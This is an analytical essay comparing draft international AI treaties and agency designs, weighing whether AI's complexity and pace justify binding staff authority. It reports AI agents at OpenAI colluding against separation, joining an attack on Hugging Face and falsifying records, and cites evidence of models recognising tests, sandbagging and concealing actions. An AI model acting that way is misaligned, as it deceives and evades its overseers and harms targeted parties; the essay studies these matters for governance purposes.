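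The government whose company is in the middle of a run has the strongest reason to object at once. If it can veto immediately, the emergency power is almost useless whenever the two powers disagree. One added sentence could rule out a veto before the thirtieth day.

Neither draft says whether the head may reissue an order when it lapses, or whether a newly lowered limit applies to a training run that was legal when it began. A head could therefore keep a temporary limit in force for years by reissuing the order each time.

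A permanent veto also favours whichever power wants looser rules, because that power can block every update while better training methods make the limit less effective. The authors propose slowing this by banning research into more efficient training, and they point out that unanimity also prevents governments from raising the limit under short-term pressure. This defence is fair if the ban works, but small groups can do some of this research on ordinary computers, and the authors admit that verifying the ban would be complex.

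### Approving and stopping training runs

Under the September draft, a government reports a planned run to the agency, along with the training code and an estimate of the run's size. If the staff do not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. However, the staff can give notice that they need more time as often as they like, so staff who disliked a run could delay it indefinitely without refusing it. The government's only remedy is to appeal to the head or the council.

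The November agreement lets American and Chinese inspectors, rather than the agency's staff, decide whether a training run may start. Inspectors from both countries must be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing beforehand. Either may refuse or demand changes. The agreement sets no deadline for their decision and provides no appeal, so the run cannot start if either inspector fails to respond. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model in France would need signatures from both the American and the Chinese inspector.

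The staff can still influence approval by maintaining the list of permitted training techniques, which the inspectors must apply, and by denying a run if they don't get enough access to its data. A company would probably worry more about the inspectors. Inspectors are not allowed to take data or storage devices out of the building, but an engineer who has read a rival's training code can remember what was in it.

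Once a run is under way, the staff in both drafts can pause it, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The September draft sets no time limit on a pause and requires no council vote. If monitoring had found something worrying, a head who had just lost the vote on the lower limit could therefore pause every run above 5 × 10²³ and achieve much the same result. The council could respond through its general oversight authority or recall her with ten votes. In the November draft, either power could veto the pause.

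The staff have an even stronger power over chips. If they judge that they cannot verify how a cluster is being used, its owner is automatically required to switch it off. Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement, a failure to verify can also have consequences, but the Board decides whether to act. The November veto would let the United States and China keep their own chips running, so the shutdown rule would reliably bind only other countries.

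### Who rules on a breach

Both drafts leave the ruling to the council. A government that suspects another of a breach files a complaint. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council can order an inspection and decide whether there was a violation. It can then require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Neither draft gives the council a deadline for its ruling.

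Suppose the United States suspects that China has a hidden data centre. Under the September draft, eight of the fifteen council members can approve a challenge inspection, and China has only one vote. China must then open the site within 24 hours, although the members of the inspection team need its approval. Under the November agreement, an inspection requires China's consent, and a ruling against China requires China's vote. The United States would have the same protection.

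Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the convention but reversed that default. The convention also bars both the accuser and the accused from voting, which in a council of two would leave nobody to vote whenever one power accused the other. The ban could work only in a larger council, which the agreement allows, but MIRI's summary says the council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of just the two powers.

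If the council is blocked, a government can still act by itself, without a prior ruling. Article XII of both drafts lets any member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence take what it calls protective actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Such evidence is easier to find because the definitions presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is aiming for superintelligence. A government could therefore use a disputed estimate of a training run's size as a legal argument for bombing a data centre.

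The council reviews such an attack afterwards. Under the September draft, a majority could condemn it, but under the November agreement, the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

The stated reason for Article XII is that states already act this way when they feel threatened, and that open rules would deter violations and limit abuse. The short deadlines are meant to persuade governments to wait for the council. But between the two countries that matter most, the article moves the decision about a breach from the council to each government's intelligence service and armed forces. Under the drafts, members also promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. Neither power seems likely to keep that promise if the other strikes its territory.

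Other countries have a different complaint about the November agreement, which is that the United States and China could amend it by themselves and the new text would bind everyone. A country that objected could leave after twelve months, but it would first have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway, because the two powers are influential and membership brings access to chips. That may be right, but states that join for those reasons would have little loyalty to the agency's rulings.

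The September draft treats smaller states better, since any member can block an amendment. But governments with hardly any AI industry could outvote the United States and China on inspections, limits and breaches, and neither country seems likely to accept that. Both are more likely to sign the November agreement, mainly because it could do little to either country without that country's consent.

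MIRI's summary suggests reaching the agreement in stages, starting with joint promises and secure channels between officials, then advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of verification. The incident channel that the two governments were developing in November 2026 would fit an early stage. None of these stages requires anyone to rule on a breach, so their success might not show whether the later stages would work.

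### Other designs for an AI agency

A council could also avoid vetoes by giving some governments more votes than others. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes an assembly where countries with advanced AI start with 100 votes each, a middle group with 50 and the rest with 25. Companies and civil society groups share another 200. If the top group had 2 countries, the middle 20 and the bottom 170, the top two would start with 200 of 5,650 votes, or 3.5 percent. Their influence would depend almost entirely on how many extra votes they received for their technological contributions.

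The rules also conflict. Critical decisions need two-thirds of all votes, but no coalition may use more than 40 percent. If all members voting the same way counted as a coalition, no critical decision could pass, so the cap presumably applies only to standing alliances.

Christoph gives experts more authority than either superintelligence draft does. A scientific board would approve research projects, while a council of governments and company leaders would enforce compliance, deciding by qualified majority. The board would include researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because they know the technology best. These researchers would vote on their employers' projects and those of competitors. The EU's scientific panel avoids this conflict of interest by excluding people who work for AI developers.

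In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares this organization to the international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering, and contrasts it with an agency that monitors companies and data centres directly. In the invented case, the country's own regulator would examine the 40,000 chips, and the international staff would judge whether the regulator was doing its job.

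Governments might accept this more easily, because fewer foreign inspectors would enter their data centres. But one company's secret run could make every other company in the country lose its certificate, so the certifier would have a strong reason to overlook it. Refusing a certificate would amount to declaring that a state had failed its obligations. In a short account of the proposal, Belfield doesn't say which body would have that power.

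Belfield's own design combines an agency that sets standards and monitors compliance with a separate agreement on chips. Only states "determined to be compliant" could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. A state that didn't comply would therefore face a serious consequence without an attack or a Security Council vote. The design could succeed because many of the steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies, and because chips go out of date within years, so a state can't rely on a stockpile for long.

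Belfield's description of the chip agreement leaves open who decides whether a country complies. He refers in one place to national rules that the agency has certified, which suggests that staff decide, and in another to participating states reassessing a country, which suggests that governments do. This matters because Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. If those governments decided who complied, China would see the rulings as export controls under another name. Belfield replies that the agreement would give China a way to regain access to chips, which present controls do not.

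Belfield also judged chip smuggling to be fairly small in scale. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a later US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, that sum would buy about 5,000 chips, enough to reach their 10²⁴ training limit in under a week. Those chips are a small share of the world's supply, so smuggling on this scale undermines a strict training limit more than it undermines Belfield's plan to keep countries away from the frontier.

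Gomes wants oversight similar to the IAEA's, with penalties that increase in steps. A violator would first be told to correct the fault, then lose its certification, and finally be referred to a multilateral enforcement body. Gomes names no council or secretariat and doesn't say who decides that a state has failed to comply, but insists that no single government, company or regulator should control enforcement. Orders to restrict chips would need cryptographic signatures from several parties, which protects against abuse but could give each signatory a veto.

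Part of the design would work without a vote. Chips would have to report regularly that they were following the rules, and any that failed to do so would lose some of their capability. A government protecting an ally could not stop this by abstaining or skipping a meeting. But someone has to verify the reports, and Gomes says only that this would be "the relevant licensing or oversight authority".

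## Whether AI's complexity and pace justify stronger staff authority

Gomes's design needs somebody to verify what AI chips report. Engineers are the obvious people to do it, because few diplomats could tell a genuine report from a forged one. The same reasoning seems to support giving an AI agency's staff more power than nuclear or chemical inspectors have. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

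1. Judging the risks of AI takes expertise that the governments on a council lack.
2. The technology changes faster than a council meets.
3. An international staff can have the expertise, and the access to companies' systems, that the job requires.
4. The staff's findings should therefore bind governments, or at least be hard to overturn.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't by themselves justify stronger staff authority. A council can take advice if it knows too little and meet more often if it meets too rarely. The staff should have authority over a decision only if they would still decide better than a council that had done both.

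### Expertise and access

The first premise is largely true. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in July that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. The United States and China are exceptions. On a council of fifteen, their delegates could ask their own governments' testers what a set of network logs meant, but most of the other thirteen would have to trust one of the two powers or the agency's staff. Expert staff would therefore help those thirteen most, by giving them an account that neither power had written, even if that account weren't binding.

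It is less clear that the staff could know enough. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the panel. They design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can study. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so independent scientists can't build their own for comparison.

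An agency could hire people who had worked on those systems, but it would struggle to keep them. UN organizations base their salaries on those of national civil services, and AI companies pay leading researchers many times as much. Even the EU had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit in September 2026. Engineers' inside knowledge would also go out of date soon after they left a company.

This may be less of a problem than it sounds. Nuclear inspectors know less about a plant than its operators do, but they can still do their job because the operators must keep records and let them in. A modest number of competent engineers could do useful work if they had a firm right to see logs, models and employees. Access is the harder part of the third premise, because only governments and companies can grant it.

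### Models every two weeks, meetings every three months

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The IAEA's Board normally meets in March, June, September and November. At Google's pace that autumn, a council with the same calendar would face about seven new models from one company between meetings.

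The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a new model isn't always more dangerous and a council can meet between its regular sessions, as the IAEA's Board did over North Korea in 1993. Suppose an investigation takes four weeks. If the council meets every three months, the finding waits another six or seven weeks on average, so the ruling comes about ten and a half weeks after the investigation begins. If the council must decide within 96 hours, as under the nuclear test ban treaty, the ruling comes after about four and a half weeks, compared with four if the staff make it. A deadline for the council therefore saves nearly as much time as letting the staff rule, and it takes no power from governments.

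Four days can still be too long when a training run is under way. A centre with 40,000 chips could pass the limit in the draft superintelligence treaties in less than a day. Suppose that stopping a harmless run for a week does 1 unit of harm, and letting a dangerous one continue for a week does 5. Staff should then stop any run with more than a one in six chance of being dangerous. They could reach that level of suspicion within hours. Some draft treaties already give the head of the agency emergency powers that lapse after 30 days.

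Quick decisions are also more often wrong. When the WHO's director-general declared an Ebola emergency before his committee had met, his first statement included a case that the WHO withdrew the same day. That mistake did little harm, but a mistaken ruling that a state had broken a treaty would be much harder to take back. The ruling is also no longer urgent once the run has stopped. Three more weeks of investigation would mean a loss of 3 units if the run was harmless, probably far less than the damage from a false accusation. The pace of AI is therefore a good reason to let staff act provisionally, but not to let them rule on whether a state broke the treaty.

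AI's pace also makes it hard to keep the rules current. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Amending a treaty is slower still. An emergency session wouldn't help much, because the governments would have to agree on new text. This strengthens the case for letting the staff's technical rules take effect unless members object.

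### Three investigators at OpenAI

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside AI safety researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examine what its AI agents had done. Their report is the best recent example of expert fact-finding about an AI incident, although it had no backing from a government or treaty.

The attack ended on July 13. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29, spent six days on its premises over three visits, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored their test, not to steal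 the answers.

The researchers' understanding changed as they saw more records. For the first two visits they had about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI gave them a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They learned only then that a term they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects was the name of an agent that had organized much of the others' work. If a rule had made expert findings final after the first visit, those findings would have been based on less than a quarter of the records.

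OpenAI also helped decide what the researchers could investigate. It set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the company's safeguards had worked. The researchers could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version.

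Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A director-general who softens a report to keep inspectors in a country makes the same compromise. The report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, where one commenter refused to call it independent and wanted the access and editorial freedom that American air accident investigators have. Another thought the team was far too small. Both complaints are fair, and both are mainly about OpenAI's terms.

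The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. An agency with a treaty right of entry could choose its own questions and publish without a company's permission.

It would still have far too much to read. Many of the 1,300 records ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one record and more than 30 working years for all of them. So the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a lot of data out of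 a draft chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but acknowledge that they might not have noticed. This weakens the third premise, and more money and better access can't fully fix the problem. An international agency's engineers would have to rely on AI to read the evidence, and the best models come from the companies and countries they would inspect. China and the United States would each have good reason to distrust a finding drafted by the other country's model.

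The records may also be unreliable, since the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them. Like nuclear inspectors, AI inspectors would have to consider that a government may have tampered with its records, but they would also have to consider that the AI itself may have done so.

### What a test can establish

Logs record what happened, but to say whether a model is dangerous, staff would also have to test it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. In experiments, some have performed below their ability during evaluation. Standard tests can also miss ordinary errors. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points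 while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

The UN panel adds that a model may have memorized published answers during training, and that leading models now score almost perfectly on more and more tests. Such tests no longer distinguish very capable models from even better ones.

These faults affect good and bad results differently. If a model completes a dangerous task under proper supervision, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability or be hiding it, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Suppose 10 percent of the models an agency tests are dangerous, and the test catches 80 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the safe ones. A model that passes then has a 2.3 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that would have been caught instead recognize the test and hold back, the chance rises to 6.6 percent. The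 staff could not tell from the results which figure was right.

A treaty could reasonably make it hard for governments to reject a finding that a model has a dangerous ability, if other testers can repeat the result. It should not make a certificate of safety binding, because that would prevent governments from acting on a danger the staff had missed.

Measurements of chips and computation should be more dependable, but the methods are immature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used, although inspectors inside data centres could often take their place. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, were fairly optimistic about the technology in the long run, but they separated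 two questions that advocates of staff authority tend to merge. Inspectors may be able to prove that a company stayed below a limit on training, but determining whether staying below it makes anyone safer needs a separate analysis.

### Why uncertainty strengthens governments' claim

Harder science may be a reason to give experts less say in ruling on a breach. In the invented case of the undeclared training run, one government wanted the staff to announce a breach whenever its probability was above 20 percent, and another only when it was above 80 percent. Both would want an announcement if the evidence pointed to 95 percent, and neither would at 5 percent. They disagree only when the probability is between 20 and 80 percent, and more cases fall in that range when the science is less settled. Staff who ruled on those cases would be choosing between the two governments' values, however good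 their estimates were.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty for policy in general and call it an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the numerical model of delegation, a council gained by letting biased staff decide, but those staff knew the right answer exactly, so the model doesn't resolve this dilemma.

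Governments can abuse uncertainty, because a delegate who wants to protect an ally can always call the evidence too uncertain. The best protection against this is for staff to publish their estimate before the council votes, so that a government has to say openly that 90 percent is not enough.

### How staff should report ambiguous evidence

When the IAEA's director-general said a bombed Syrian building was "very likely" a reactor, he didn't say what probability he meant. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the UN's members, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" as at least 90 percent. It separately rates its confidence in each conclusion, based on the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. An AI agency could adopt both scales before its first case, when governments don't yet know which wording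 would favor them.

A single probability has a weakness, though. It mixes the inspectors' evidence with how suspicious they were to begin with. Some forensic scientists avoid this by reporting only how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. If the logs in the invented case are six times as probable under one large run as under several small experiments, each government can combine that ratio with its own starting view:

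odds of a breach afterwards = odds beforehand × 6.

A government that had put the chance at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, arrives at 60 percent. One that had started at 5 percent arrives at 24 percent, and one that had started at 50 percent arrives at 86 percent. All three can accept the staff's figure and still disagree about the case, and everyone can see that they disagree because they trusted the accused state to different degrees at the start. However, somebody still has to choose which innocent explanations to compare, and diplomats may misread the ratio as the odds of guilt.

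Staff can also clarify ambiguous evidence by checking another source. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI work: security features built into chips, devices that monitor the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. A second piece of evidence with a ratio of six would take the first government from 60 to 90 percent, but only if the two pieces would not mislead for the same reason. A batch of related experiments on a tight schedule might look like one run in both the power data and the network logs, so an interview with an engineer would probably add more than another sensor.

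Staff should also say what they could not see. Wijk and colleagues estimated that their records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board, and their report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI's redactions affected the conclusions. An agency that has to protect trade secrets could easily do the same. If a state is withholding the missing records, Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat the refusal as a procedural violation, so staff would not have to guess what the records contain.

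### Independent panels instead of powerful staff

If governments mainly lack knowledge, they could get it from scientists who have no authority. The IPCC is the usual model. Volunteer scientists write its long reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, but they can't keep a sentence that a determined government wants to remove. In Berlin in April 2014, governments cut from one summary several charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, though they stayed in the full report.

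Having governments approve a summary helps because a government finds it hard to dispute what it has approved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed.

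The UN's panel on AI leans towards scientific freedom. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the panel with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any country or employer. The panel synthesizes existing research and publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. It may not prescribe policy or cover military AI. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote and appointed the members in February 2026 from a list that the secretary-general had drawn up, according to the United Nations.

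The panel does not need any government's approval for what it writes. Its July report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, who need not agree with every point. Bengio and colleagues write the *International AI Safety Report* in a similar way. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate experts to comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change.

| Source of findings | Who controls the final text | Timing |
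|---|---|---|
| IPCC summaries | Governments, line by line, within limits that the authors set | Every five to eight years or so |
| Bengio and colleagues | The writers, after comments from governments' nominees | Yearly |
| UN panel on AI | Its 40 members | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| Wijk and colleagues | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information | Six weeks after the attack ended |

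The panel has worked quickly by UN standards. It first met in March 2026, published a preliminary report on July 1, and expects to finish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Even so, parts of the preliminary report were soon out of date. It listed a top score of 45 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for its newest model, though that model used tools.

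The briefs suit the technology better. The first came out on September 21, ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarizes its conclusions: OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices, and current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The terms agreed with OpenAI had excluded the causes in training from the METR investigation, but those terms did not bind the UN's scientists. The brief did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

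A panel like this can't replace inspectors, because it has no right to see anyone's logs. It also has problems with independence. The General Assembly gave it secretariat support only "within existing resources" and encouraged private donors to contribute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. Having several panels is also less of a check than it seems, because their membership overlaps. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the EU's scientific panel, so when the three agree, it is partly because they share a member.

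The IPCC's practice of having governments approve text line by line would work badly for inspection reports, because the United States or China could strike out any sentence about its own companies. But it might work well for agreeing on methods before any state is accused. Governments could approve how staff estimate computation, what "very likely" means and which tests count as evidence of a dangerous ability. Staff would then apply those methods without further approval, and a government that disliked a result would have to explain why it had accepted the method.

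### What powerful states would accept

The United States objected even to a panel that can only write reports. An American diplomat said that it "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the members had not been selected transparently, the Inquirer reported. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states remain the decisive decision-makers in international work on AI, although companies and civil society groups now take part in much of it. His conclusion concerns mostly non-binding commitments, and governments would surely guard their position more closely if a finding could stop a national champion's training run.

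This objection is a political prediction and could be wrong. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into fairly quick cooperation, and suggest that a near miss with AI might do the same. The Hugging Face attack has not had that effect so far. Frightened governments might also prefer to inspect each other directly, as the two superpowers later did with their missiles, rather than empower an international staff.

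### The steps that staff could take over

AI's complexity and pace support giving staff almost full authority over the first three of the six steps from suspicion to sanction. Staff should be able to open an inquiry without waiting for a government to ask, order a company to preserve its records at once, and report their measurements without anyone editing the figures. The METR investigation shows what can happen without these powers, since the party under investigation chose the dates and could remove information from the published report.

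Staff should also take the fourth step and say what the facts show, in a text that the council cannot change. This would give them less authority than the argument's conclusion would, because governments could still vote against a finding. But it fits the state of the science better. Staff will sometimes have to revise their findings, as Wijk and colleagues did, which is easier if no penalty already depends on those findings.

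The argument mostly fails at the fifth step. Ruling that a state is in breach requires judging how much doubt to tolerate, and neither AI's difficulty nor its speed gives engineers a better claim to make that judgment. The exceptions are breaches that anyone can check, such as a missed deadline or an undeclared building full of chips. For penalties, AI's speed justifies only a short pause that expires automatically.

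This division need not be permanent, because an agency could test which questions are really technical. It could give the same records from past or invented cases to separate teams in, say, Beijing, Nairobi and San Francisco, and compare their conclusions. If the teams agreed on one type of breach in nineteen cases out of twenty, the council would have good reason to let staff rule on that type. Agreement in only twelve would show that the answer still depended on who was judging.
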